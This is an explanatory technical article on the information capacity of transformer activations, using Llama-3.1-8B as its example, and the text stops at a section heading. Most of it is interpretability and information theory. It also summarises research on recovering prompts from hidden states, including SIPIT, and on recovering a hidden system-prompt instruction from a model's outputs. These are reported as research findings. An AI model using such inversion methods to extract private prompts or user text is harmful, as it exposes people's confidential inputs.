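# How much information transformer activations carry, and what random-projection bounds say about it

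## Transformer activations, features and bits

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token position as a vector of a few thousand numbers, which dozens of layers revise in turn. How much information such a vector holds depends on what "holds" means. Discussions of this question often cite theorems about how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a high-dimensional space, or how well a random compression preserves distances, but these theorems do not always concern the quantity under discussion.

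The running example is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model whose weights Meta has published. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a vocabulary rounded to 128,000 tokens. The exact vocabulary size is 128,256, according to a configuration file for a compressed copy of the model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files.

### One token through a forward pass

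*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" to show why distant words matter. The verb must be plural to agree with "keys", even though "cabinet" is next to it. Suppose each word is one token and the model has just reached "cabinet". A forward pass is one complete run of the model from that point to a prediction.

The starting vector for "cabinet" is its row in the embedding matrix, which has one row of 4,096 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. At this point the vector depends only on that token, so it would be the same after "The lock on the".

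The vector then goes through 32 blocks, each made of an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither layer replaces the vector. Each computes an update from it and adds the update on. If h is the vector on entering a block, the block computes

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

and passes h″ to the next block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Layers "read" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by addition. (They read a rescaled copy, a detail that most accounts leave out of the equations.) In Llama-3.1-8B the final vector is therefore a sum of 65 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

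Only attention moves information from one position to another. Each attention layer in this model has 32 heads. Each head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from each position up to and including the current one. Queries, keys and values are all vectors of 128 numbers. The inner product of the query with a key, divided by √128, scores how relevant that key's position is. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. A final matrix maps the outputs of all the heads back to 4,096 numbers. This lets a head at "cabinet" whose query matches the key at "keys" bring over the information that the subject is plural. The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and maps the result back to 4,096.

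After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into 128,256 scores, one per token, and softmax turns these into the next-token distribution. If the model has processed the sentence correctly, "are" gets more probability than "is". The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

On that next run, the new position needs the keys and values of all earlier positions. These don't change, because no position has access to later tokens, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 key-value heads for its 32 query heads, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives speed and a smaller cache as the reasons for this design. In each layer, the cache holds 8 keys and 8 values per position, each with 128 numbers. That makes 2,048 numbers per layer and 65,536 over the 32 layers, which is sixteen times the width of the residual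 stream. Later positions have no other access to the internal state at "cabinet", because the software discards the final residual vector there once the model has produced the distribution.

All these vectors are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. The weights are the entries of the matrices, about eight billion numbers in this case, and they stay fixed after training. The difference matters for any claim about capacity, because a model can store the capital of Mongolia in its weights while the vector at "cabinet" contains nothing about Mongolia.

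### Bits, entropy and mutual information

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, and identifying one of 128,256 equally likely tokens takes log₂ 128,256, or just under 17 bits.

Unequal odds lower the average. Entropy measures this average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

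Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 1/2 after "The keys to the cabinet", "were" 1/4, and "have" and "can" 1/8 each. The entropy of this distribution is 1.75 bits, far below 17 bits. The term −log₂ p(x) is the surprise of a single outcome, so "are" has one bit of surprise and "have" has three. Averaging the surprise over the tokens of a real text gives the model's cross-entropy on that text, and summing it gives the total cross-entropy. The first and longest stage of a language model's training consists of lowering this average (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

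Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Let X be whether the subject is singular or plural, with equal odds, so that H(X) is one bit. Let Y be a reading of the activation vector that is right 90% of the time for singular and plural subjects alike. Seeing Y leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X, so Y carries 0.53 bits of information about it. If Y were right only half the time for each, it would carry none. The figure also depends on the inputs. If every subject in the corpus were plural, H(X) would be zero and no vector could carry any information about X. Mutual information also doesn't show that the model uses what an observer can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a limit of information-theoretic measures in general.

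### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input whose value the model may represent, such as whether the subject is plural, but the term has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and work with the idea of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require that, in addition to being represented, a feature must affect the model's behaviour when it is changed inside the model. The looser sense, which requires only representation, is enough for questions of capacity, but any count of "the features in a model" is as vague as the definition.

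According to the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If φ₁, …, φₘ are the directions, the activation vector is roughly a weighted sum,

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ,

where αᵢ is the strength of feature i on the present input. The inner product of h with the plural direction should then be large when the subject is plural, and adding some of that direction to h should make "are" more likely relative to "is". Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, on which some concepts work like this, and substantial evidence against the claim that all do. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation.

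The usual way to test it is with a linear probe. A researcher records the activation vectors for many sentences, labels each sentence as singular or plural, and fits a simple classifier, often logistic regression, to predict the label from the vector. The result is one fixed probe vector and a threshold, so applying the probe takes a single inner product (a linear readout). A successful probe shows that the information can be read out linearly, though the probe may be detecting something merely correlated with the feature. Levine notes that showing the model uses the direction requires an intervention, such as overwriting that component of the vector with its value from a different sentence and observing whether the output changes.

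The feature directions need not line up with the 4,096 coordinates. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that rotating the whole residual stream, and rotating every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate is special. Whether a vector is "sparse" or "dense" therefore depends on the basis, because a vector with a single active feature can have 4,096 nonzero coordinates.

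If feature directions had to be perpendicular, the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B could hold at most 4,096 of them, one per dimension. The model would probably benefit from more, since the MLPs in its first 16 blocks have 229,376 hidden units in total, 56 for each dimension of the stream that carries their outputs. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use more feature directions than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. The idea predates *Toy Models of Superposition*, but that paper gave it its standard form and demonstrated it in small networks trained to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, with each feature absent four times in five, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite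 directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a regular pentagon.

In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, while directions two steps apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. The table gives the linear readout of each of the five features when every active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
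| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Levine calculates the first entry of the middle row, where the readout for feature 1 is 1.31 instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The interference in that row does little harm, because a nonlinear step that sets negative numbers to zero leaves only the two active features nonzero. In the last row, feature 2 is absent, but its readout is higher than those of features 1 and 3, which are present. No other readout method could do better from the vector alone, because the sum of directions 1 and 3 is the same vector as direction 2 at strength 0.62. The arrangement is workable only because such pairs are known to be rare.

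The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the number of directions that can fit in a space, with the overlap between any two below a given small limit, grows exponentially with the dimension, so a high-dimensional space can hold far more of them than the plane. This makes superposition possible in a large model but does not show that it happens there. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy networks, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

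A probe needs a labelled feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small separate network that takes an activation vector h, computes from it a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of learned directions, its dictionary. Its training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute strengths and λ sets the price of using them. A common variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest strengths, with k typically between 32 and 150. Researchers have published sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, and the directions these tools find are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Whether they are the features that the model itself uses, or a coordinate system that happens to describe its activations conveniently, Levine leaves as an open question.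 There is a plainer difficulty for anyone who wants to count features. The designer chooses the length of the list, and often the number of active entries too, so neither figure is a straightforward measurement of the model.

From here on, d is the width of the residual stream (4,096 in the running example), m is the number of features, and k is the number of features active on one input. The tolerance ε is the largest error or the largest overlap that a bound allows, and we specify which each time. For the pentagon, d is 2, m is 5, and the largest overlap, ignoring sign, is 0.81.

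### Three questions

How many bits fit into one activation vector? Does the model spread them over the whole vector or concentrate them in a few active features? How much of this can we settle with theorems about directions and distances?

The number of feature directions in a model can be very different from the number of bits an activation carries. Suppose that a model has a million feature directions in its 4,096 dimensions, with tolerably small overlaps, and that any one input activates 200 of them. There are about 2 to the power 2,740 ways to choose 200 features out of a million, so identifying the active set takes at most about 2,740 bits, plus a few bits per active feature for its strength. If each feature were instead on or off independently with equal odds, identifying the active set would take a million bits, but the vector has only 65,536 (4,096 numbers at 16 bits each). The directions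 themselves are part of the fixed weights, so the vector only has to indicate which of them are active. A theorem that guarantees room for the directions is therefore about their number, m, and doesn't determine the number of bits. Measuring 2,740 bits wouldn't show how the information is arranged either, since two thirds of a bit in every coordinate gives about the same total.

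## Four meanings of the capacity of an activation vector

"Capacity" can mean four quantities: raw capacity, the packing number, channel capacity and usable information. For the same 4,096 numbers, they can differ by a factor of more than a thousand. The figure of 65,536 bits is the raw capacity, which counts every pattern of digits that a residual-stream vector could store. Far fewer bits may remain recoverable after a little noise, be readable by a probe, or affect the model's next prediction.

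### Raw capacity and the packing number

Raw capacity is width times bits per number, which is 65,536 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. No method can read more than this from the stored vector, but the limit is loose. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format in which Meta released the model, more than 15,000 of the 65,536 possible bit patterns for each number represent values with magnitude below 10⁻²⁰, which are effectively zero.

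The packing number leaves out such differences. Suppose that a reader knows a vector only to within an error of ε, the tolerance. Two states are certain to be distinguishable only if they are more than 2ε apart. The packing number M is the largest number of states that one can choose with every pair at least that far apart, and log₂ M is the corresponding number of bits. If the vectors can lie anywhere within a distance R of the origin, then

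(R/2ε)^d ≤ M ≤ (1 + R/ε)^d.

Both bounds come from comparing volumes, which grow as the d-th power of the radius. For the upper bound, balls of radius ε around the chosen states don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε. For the lower bound, once there is no room for another state, every point in the region is within 2ε of a chosen state, so balls of radius 2ε around the chosen states cover the region.

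| Tolerance ε | Lower bound for d = 4,096 | Upper bound for d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| R/8 | 8,192 bits | 12,984 bits |
| R/20 | 13,607 bits | 17,991 bits |
| R/200 | 27,213 bits | 31,339 bits |

Making the tolerance ε ten times smaller adds about 3.3 bits per coordinate, so the packing number is defined only for a particular ε. The table also assumes that activation vectors can lie anywhere in the ball. The vectors a model produces from real text occupy a much smaller part of it, so their packing number can be far lower.

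### Channel capacity

A tolerance puts a hard limit on the error. Random noise usually has no such limit, and Claude Shannon's channel capacity covers that case. If a coordinate has average power P (its mean square) and picks up independent Gaussian noise of variance N, the most information it can convey is

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits.

At a signal-to-noise ratio P/N of 15, this is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits per coordinate, or 8,192 bits for the vector. A ratio of 1 gives 2,048 bits, and a ratio of 255 gives 16,384.

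The formula comes from a packing argument in which the noise sets the tolerance. In 4,096 dimensions, the length of the noise vector is almost always within a few per cent of √(4,096N), so each state needs a ball of about that radius to itself. The noisy vectors all lie within a larger ball of radius about √(4,096(P + N)). Dividing the larger ball's volume by the smaller ball's gives room for (1 + P/N)^2,048 states, and the logarithm of this number is the capacity. This is the maximum over all ways of choosing the states, and a trained network may carry far less.

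*GRIP* (2026) deliberately builds such a channel to limit how much a passage of text can contribute to a language model's reasoning. It compresses each passage to four numbers and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1. With a signal power of about 1, the formula gives 2 bits per passage, the lower end of the paper's estimate of 2 to 4 bits. An ordinary forward pass contains no deliberate noise, so anyone who quotes a channel capacity for the residual stream has to choose the noise variance N.

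### Usable information

Usable information depends on the reader as well as the vector. Let V be the set of predictors available to the reader, such as all linear probes. The usable information that h provides about a feature X is

H(X) − min E[−log₂ f(X|h)],

where the minimum is over the predictors f in V. The second term is the reader's cross-entropy with the best predictor it has.

Suppose that two coordinates each take the values +1 and −1 independently with equal probability, and that the feature is whether they agree. The vector determines the feature completely, so the mutual information is one bit. A linear probe can do no better than guessing, so the information it can use is zero. A reader that can multiply the two coordinates gets the whole bit. If an MLP writes their product to a third coordinate, a linear probe can get the whole bit too. Processing a vector can increase the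 usable information about a feature, but never the mutual information.

This quantity depends on more than the width d. If a vector encoded 4,096 independent yes-or-no features along perpendicular directions, and each was equally likely to be yes or no, linear probes could extract 4,096 bits. If the reader's target is the next token, the maximum is just under 17 bits at any width. The next section describes experiments that train a vector to store a text, with the model itself as the reader.

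### Mutual information in a deterministic network

Mutual information seems to avoid the choice of a reader, but it behaves awkwardly here. Let S be the prompt. With fixed weights and exact arithmetic, S determines h, so no uncertainty about h remains once S is known. It follows that

I(S;h) = H(h) ≤ H(S).

The vector at "cabinet" can't have more entropy than the five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet". That is at most 85 bits, the entropy if all five-token sequences were equally likely, and real text is much more predictable. If a model's cross-entropy on some kind of text is 3 bits per token, the entropy of a 100-token passage is at most about 300 bits, less than half a percent of the raw capacity.

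When every prompt has its own vector, the inequality becomes an equality and I(S;h) equals H(S). This would be true at every layer with that property, even in an untrained network, so we can't learn from this value what the layers do. Adding noise or rounding the activations makes the value vary, but it then depends on how much noise or rounding the researcher chose.

Two prompts to Llama-3.1-8B show how strong this dependence is. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) compared the model's final-layer vectors for 100,000 prompts and found that the closest two were 0.62 apart. Suppose a coin toss picks one of these two prompts, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every coordinate of its vector. The best guess from the noisy vector is then right 99.9% of the time, and the vector carries almost one bit about the choice.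 With the same network but a standard deviation of 1, the best guess is right 62% of the time, and the vector carries less than a tenth of a bit.

Rounding has a similar effect. Halving the rounding step adds at most one bit of entropy per coordinate, or 4,096 bits for the vector. Once every prompt rounds to a different point, the entropy equals H(S) and finer rounding adds nothing.

### Injectivity and its premises

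A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a transformer of the kind described above gives every prompt a different final vector at the last position, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. This isn't obvious, since normalisation discards the length of a vector and attention averages many values into one.

The proof assumes that the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite. It also assumes that every component of the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero. Finally, the proof assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step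 sizes between 0 and 1.

For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. A curve in a plane has measure zero, so a point drawn at random from the plane has zero probability of landing on it. One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final vectors is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass that token's embedding straight through. If they first differ earlier, one attention head can fetch the token at that position. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights for which at least one pair shares a final vector also form a set of measure zero.

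If the initial weights are drawn at random, training has zero probability of moving them onto that set in any finite number of steps. This is because a gradient-descent step, except on another set of measure zero, stretches and bends the space of weights without flattening any region of positive volume. Someone who edits the weights by hand can still create a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

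These premises idealise how developers train large models. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but excludes gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are both common in practice.

Finite precision is a more basic problem for claims about capacity. The theorem is about real numbers, and a single real number has enough digits to give every possible prompt its own label. Llama-3.1-8B's final vector, stored in 16-bit numbers, can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values. There are 128,256ⁿ possible prompts of n tokens, which exceeds that limit when n is above about 3,860. The model accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so some of them must share a stored final vector. Such collisions don't contradict the theorem and may never occur on text that anyone would write, but because they are possible,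 the theorem can't establish how many bits a stored vector holds.

### Collision tests and prompt recovery

The collision tests use stored vectors, so they are evidence about finite precision. Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a mixed text collection. They made about 5 billion comparisons per model and found no collisions in any of six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end, compared with a collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. Some of this growth comes from the vectors getting longer. Von Strauss found that activation vectors lengthen with depth, and that the separation between prompts stays roughly constant when divided by the average length.

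Billions of comparisons without a collision demonstrate only a few bits of capacity, because the number of pairs grows as the square of the number of states. Separating 100,000 prompts demonstrates log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits. In a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took ten prompts with very similar vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collisions. A single set with that many pairs would have about 830,000 members, and separating them all would demonstrate less than 20 bits.

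The same paper introduces SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the activation vectors at every position of a chosen layer. Starting at the first position, SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector, using gradients to choose which to try first. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. Recovery succeeds even from inexact vectors if the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates' vectors. The packing number is based on the same condition.

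On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error from a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, trying an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary at each position.

SIPIT recovers a whole prompt exactly, but it needs little information from any one vector. The preceding tokens are already known, so each vector only has to identify one more token, which takes at most 17 bits. Recovering the whole prompt from the last vector alone would require that vector to hold all of it. Nikolaou and colleagues regard this as possible in principle but leave an efficient method to future work.

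### What a lossless vector leaves open

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* describes the representations as lossless. This is correct in the sense of the theorem, but the theorem also covers an untrained network with random weights. Such a network preserves the prompt as completely as a trained one but can't predict anything from it. Injectivity therefore doesn't show how much of the preserved information the model uses.

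One of the paper's tests shows the gap. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each 50 tokens long, and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The next token is "dog" every time, but the closest two final vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 6.2 apart, so the vector distinguished all 10,000 passages. That is over 13 bits of information with no effect on the predicted token. This information could have slightly altered the probabilities of other tokens, but it could not have affected anything else, because the software discards the final vector after the prediction.

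An informal experiment with toy transformers examined what happens to information that is no longer useful. The models learned to predict sequences in which the result of a coin toss affected the tokens for a while and then stopped mattering. The result stayed in the residual stream afterwards. Deleting it then did not change prediction accuracy, whereas deleting it earlier made the predictions much worse. With only one coin toss to track, models with a narrower stream still kept the result, probably because attention could recompute it from the earlier tokens. With many tosses, the narrower models lost some of the results, starting with the oldest. The experiment is small, but it shows that training only for prediction puts little pressure on a network to delete information while there is room.

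How much a reader can recover also depends on its method and computing budget. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover ten-token web passages from the final-layer vectors of GPT-2. Their method adjusts an artificial embedding until it reproduces the observed vector, then tests the nearest real tokens. It recovered 35% of the passages exactly with 600 steps and 100 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The errors were mostly common words such as prepositions, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. In a direct comparison, SIPIT recovered all 100 passages. A larger search budget increases the usable information without changing the mutual information between passage and vectors.

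The gap can be wider when the reader has only the model's outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result to the probabilities that a model assigns to its responses. Different system prompts (hidden instructions that precede a conversation) almost surely lead to different distributions, so an unlimited supply of responses would identify the prompt. The paper also tests recovery in practice, using 10,000 number sequences generated by a model instructed to love a particular animal. Although the theorem applies equally to every attempt to recover the instruction from these numbers, seven standard search methods never named the animal in 20 attempts each, while the paper's own method named it in 18 of 20.

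### Rounding the activations

Quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a coarse grid, can give an upper bound on how many bits a model needs per activation vector. If a model with 4,096 coordinates in its residual stream worked as well as before with b bits in each, then b × 4,096 bits would be enough for everything it does with a vector. That comes to 32,768 bits at 8 bits per coordinate, 16,384 at 4 and 8,192 at 2. The real requirement could be much lower.

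The bound covers only the vectors that the software rounds. Quantised models often round the copy of the stream that a layer multiplies by its weights but keep the running sum at 16 bits. The bound then applies to that layer's input but not to what the stream carries between blocks. Rounding the weights, as Nikolaou and colleagues did in their low-precision tests, gives no bound on the activations.

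Von Strauss rounded the activations of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a sample drawn from 100,000 texts. No prompts collided at 8 bits, but 1,713 pairs did at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. He rounded the vectors after the model had finished and did not feed them back in, so the test measures which states remain distinguishable, not how much accuracy the model would lose.

A limit on rounding error explains why collisions appear between these two settings. Rounding with a step of δ moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and so moves a vector of 4,096 coordinates by at most 32δ. Two vectors more than 64δ apart therefore stay distinct. With von Strauss's grid, this guarantee holds at 8 bits if the largest coordinate in the layer is less than about twice the smallest distance between two prompts, and at 4 bits if it is less than about an eighth of that distance. The 4-bit condition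 failed in the deeper layers, where the collisions occurred.

The guarantee depends on the largest coordinate because the grid has to reach that far, so a few outliers can make the grid too coarse for the other coordinates. Suppose one coordinate is 100 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A 4-bit grid from −100 to 100 has a step of 13.3, so all the ordinary coordinates round to zero. An 8-bit grid has a step of 0.78. If the ordinary coordinates are Gaussian, each then has about 2.4 bits of entropy, and the whole vector has at most about 9,800 bits instead of the nominal 32,768.

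Outliers thus make quantisation results hard to interpret. A model that fails with 4-bit activations may need far fewer than 16,384 bits but have an unsuitable quantisation grid, and one that works with 8-bit activations may use much less than 8 bits in most coordinates.

Some quantisation methods rotate the activations first. A suitable rotation mixes all 4,096 coordinates in equal proportions, so the outlier of 100 contributes only 100/64, or about 1.6, to each. If the largest coordinate after the rotation is 6, a 4-bit grid has a step of 0.8, almost as fine as that of the 8-bit grid before rotation. The rotation loses no information, because the software can reverse it or build it into the neighbouring weight matrices. The number of bits a model appears to need per coordinate therefore depends partly on the basis used for rounding.

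The Gaussian formula also overstates capacity when a few coordinates hold much of the power. Suppose the average signal-to-noise ratio is 15 but one coordinate has half of the total power. Adding up the capacities of the separate coordinates gives about 6,330 bits instead of 8,192, since doubling the power of a strong coordinate adds only about half a bit. An outlier that has nearly the same value on every prompt contributes even less, because its value is predictable despite its large power.

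### Adding noise to the activations

A model that still works when its activations are noisy can't depend on differences that the noise hides. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two sentences and an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals, in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every attention layer and MLP at the positions of one sentence. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at least 95% accurate up to a standard deviation of 0.010. The limit was 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, but these limits can't be used to rank the models by robustness because they aren't adjusted for the size of each model's activations.

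The conversion into bits also depends on the size of the activations. If the noise from the 64 layer outputs in Llama-3.1-8B accumulated in the residual stream, its standard deviation would reach 0.010 × √64 = 0.08. The Gaussian formula would then give 2 bits per coordinate for a signal with a standard deviation of 0.31, and 3.6 bits for one with a standard deviation of 1. This conversion is rough because each layer also processes the noise from earlier layers.

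Fornasiere and colleagues also tested dropout, which sets each coordinate to zero with a fixed probability and scales up the rest to compensate. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated a probability of 0.46. The remaining 54% of coordinates keep all their digits, so the upper bound on what each layer output can carry is about 35,400 bits. The Gaussian formula would give only about 2,300 bits at this dropout rate, which has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.17, but the formula doesn't apply because dropout errors are not Gaussian.

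The task is a more serious limitation than the conversion. Choosing between two sentences takes one bit, and 95% accuracy takes only 0.71 bits. The experiment shows that the topic of a sentence survives this much noise, but not whether the model could still write code or follow a long argument.

Other experiments show that a model's tolerance varies with the state and with the direction of the error. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that when an activation is moved gradually from its value on one prompt towards its value on another, the output hardly changes at first, then changes abruptly at a boundary. Randomly initialised models have no such stable regions, and the boundaries become sharper with training and model size. A packing number with a single ε describes this poorly, because a large error inside a region may matter less than a small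 one near its boundary.

Later layers may also remove some of the error. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and followed its effect through the subsequent layers. The angle between the altered and unaltered streams shrank, and the component along the added vector decayed exponentially. Either result alone could occur without any attenuation. The angle would shrink if later layers added the same large updates to both streams, and the component would decay if later layers moved the difference into other directions. Together, the two results make some attenuation more likely.

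In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the direction of an error matters in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how far they could turn an early activation vector towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, before the activations at the second-to-last layer changed substantially. Some of the directions came from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

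All six models tolerated small changes, but they were more sensitive to a single concept direction than to a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim quantify this with an exponent p, which is 2 if mixing makes no difference. They measured about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. The difference is modest. For two equally sensitive directions, p = 2.3 means that an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a change along one direction to have the same effect. Sensitivity varied much more between individual directions. On one measure of the change in output, the most sensitive direction produced up to 70 times the response of the least sensitive one, so no single value of N in the Gaussian formula can describe how much error the model tolerates.

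## How much text one vector can store

Researchers can test how much a model can extract from a vector by searching for one that makes the model write a chosen text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports single vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book. An ordinary embedding in the same position identifies one token, which takes at most 17 bits.

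### Cramming a text into a vector

Cramming puts one extra vector in front of the text, where the model would normally receive the embedding of a token. The vector's numbers start at random values. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the extra vector can store anything about the text. Each optimisation step has three parts:

1. The model processes the vector followed by the text, and gives each token of the text a probability based on the vector and the tokens before it.
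2. The software calculates the text's total cross-entropy from these probabilities.
3. The software computes how this total depends on each number in the vector (the gradient), and changes the numbers slightly to lower it.

Kuratov and colleagues optimized a separate vector for each text, using up to 5,000 steps. This took 10 to 20 minutes per text on one graphics processor for the larger models and longer texts.

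During these steps the model always receives the correct preceding tokens, even where it would have chosen different ones, a practice called teacher forcing. Kuratov and colleagues tested 50 texts at each length and counted a length as achieved if the model's first choice was right for more than 99% of tokens under teacher forcing.

They also measured the information gain, which is the text's total cross-entropy without the vector minus its total with it. If a passage has a total cross-entropy of 5,000 bits without the vector and 200 bits with it, the gain is 4,800 bits. The table lists results for five of their 14 models.

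| Model | Width | Longest text, books (tokens) | Longest text, random words (tokens) | Gain, books (bits) | Gain, random words (bits) | Bits per dimension, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 | 1.04 |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 384 | 249 | 1,901 | 1,852 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 | 0.39 |
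| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 | 0.52 |

The books come from PG-19, a collection of Project Gutenberg texts that some of the models probably saw in training. Fan fiction published after October 2024 gave almost the same figures, so memorisation doesn't explain the results. On the fan fiction, Llama-3.1-8B again reached 1,568 tokens, with a gain of 4,769 bits.

### Bits per dimension

For Llama-3.1-8B, a gain of 4,866 bits over 4,096 dimensions is about 1.2 bits per dimension. Each dimension is stored as a 16-bit number, so this is about 7% of the raw capacity. Llama-3.2-1B has half the width and less than half the gain, or about 1.0 bits per dimension (6.5% of raw capacity). Pythia-1.4B has the same width as Llama-3.2-1B but reached only 0.39 bits per dimension (2.4%), so width alone doesn't determine the gain.

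Kuratov and colleagues define utilisation in tokens, which gives a higher percentage. At 17 bits per token, 65,536 bits could specify 3,862 arbitrary tokens. Llama-3.1-8B predicts 1,094 more tokens of a book correctly with the vector than without it, which is 28% of 3,862. But a book's tokens are much more predictable than arbitrary ones, and the gain is only about 4.4 bits for each additional correct token.

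In 16-bit numbers, the vector takes up 8,192 bytes, while the plain text of the 1,568 tokens takes up about a fifth less. Cramming therefore reduces the number of positions the model has to process, but not the storage needed.

### Why the gain in bits is steadier than the token count

A vector can store more tokens of predictable text because it has to supply fewer bits for each one. If a vector can supply 4,800 bits and the model's average surprisal is 3 bits per token, the vector can store 1,600 tokens. At 6 bits per token, it can store only 800. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a vector stores half as many tokens of random words as of books but supplies only 7% fewer bits.

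Kuratov and colleagues found the same pattern across text lengths. When a text's total cross-entropy was below a threshold specific to the model, the vector could store the whole text. Above the threshold, the vector still reduced the cross-entropy by roughly the same number of bits. The Pythia models are an exception. For Pythia-1.4B, this reduction was 40% larger on random words than on books, though the token count differed by only 13%.

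The collision tests in the previous section demonstrated only as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of prompts compared, which would be fewer than six for fifty texts. Cramming fifty texts successfully supports a stronger conclusion because the texts are a sample. Suppose a researcher draws texts at random from N equally likely ones and finds a vector for nearly every text drawn. Most of the N texts must then have a vector. Different texts need different vectors, so there are at least N/2 vectors, and identifying one of them takes at least log₂ N − 1 bits.

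The 99% threshold makes little difference to this argument, because correcting 15 wrong tokens in a text of 1,568 takes fewer than 400 bits, including the bits that specify their positions.

### A bound on reachable texts

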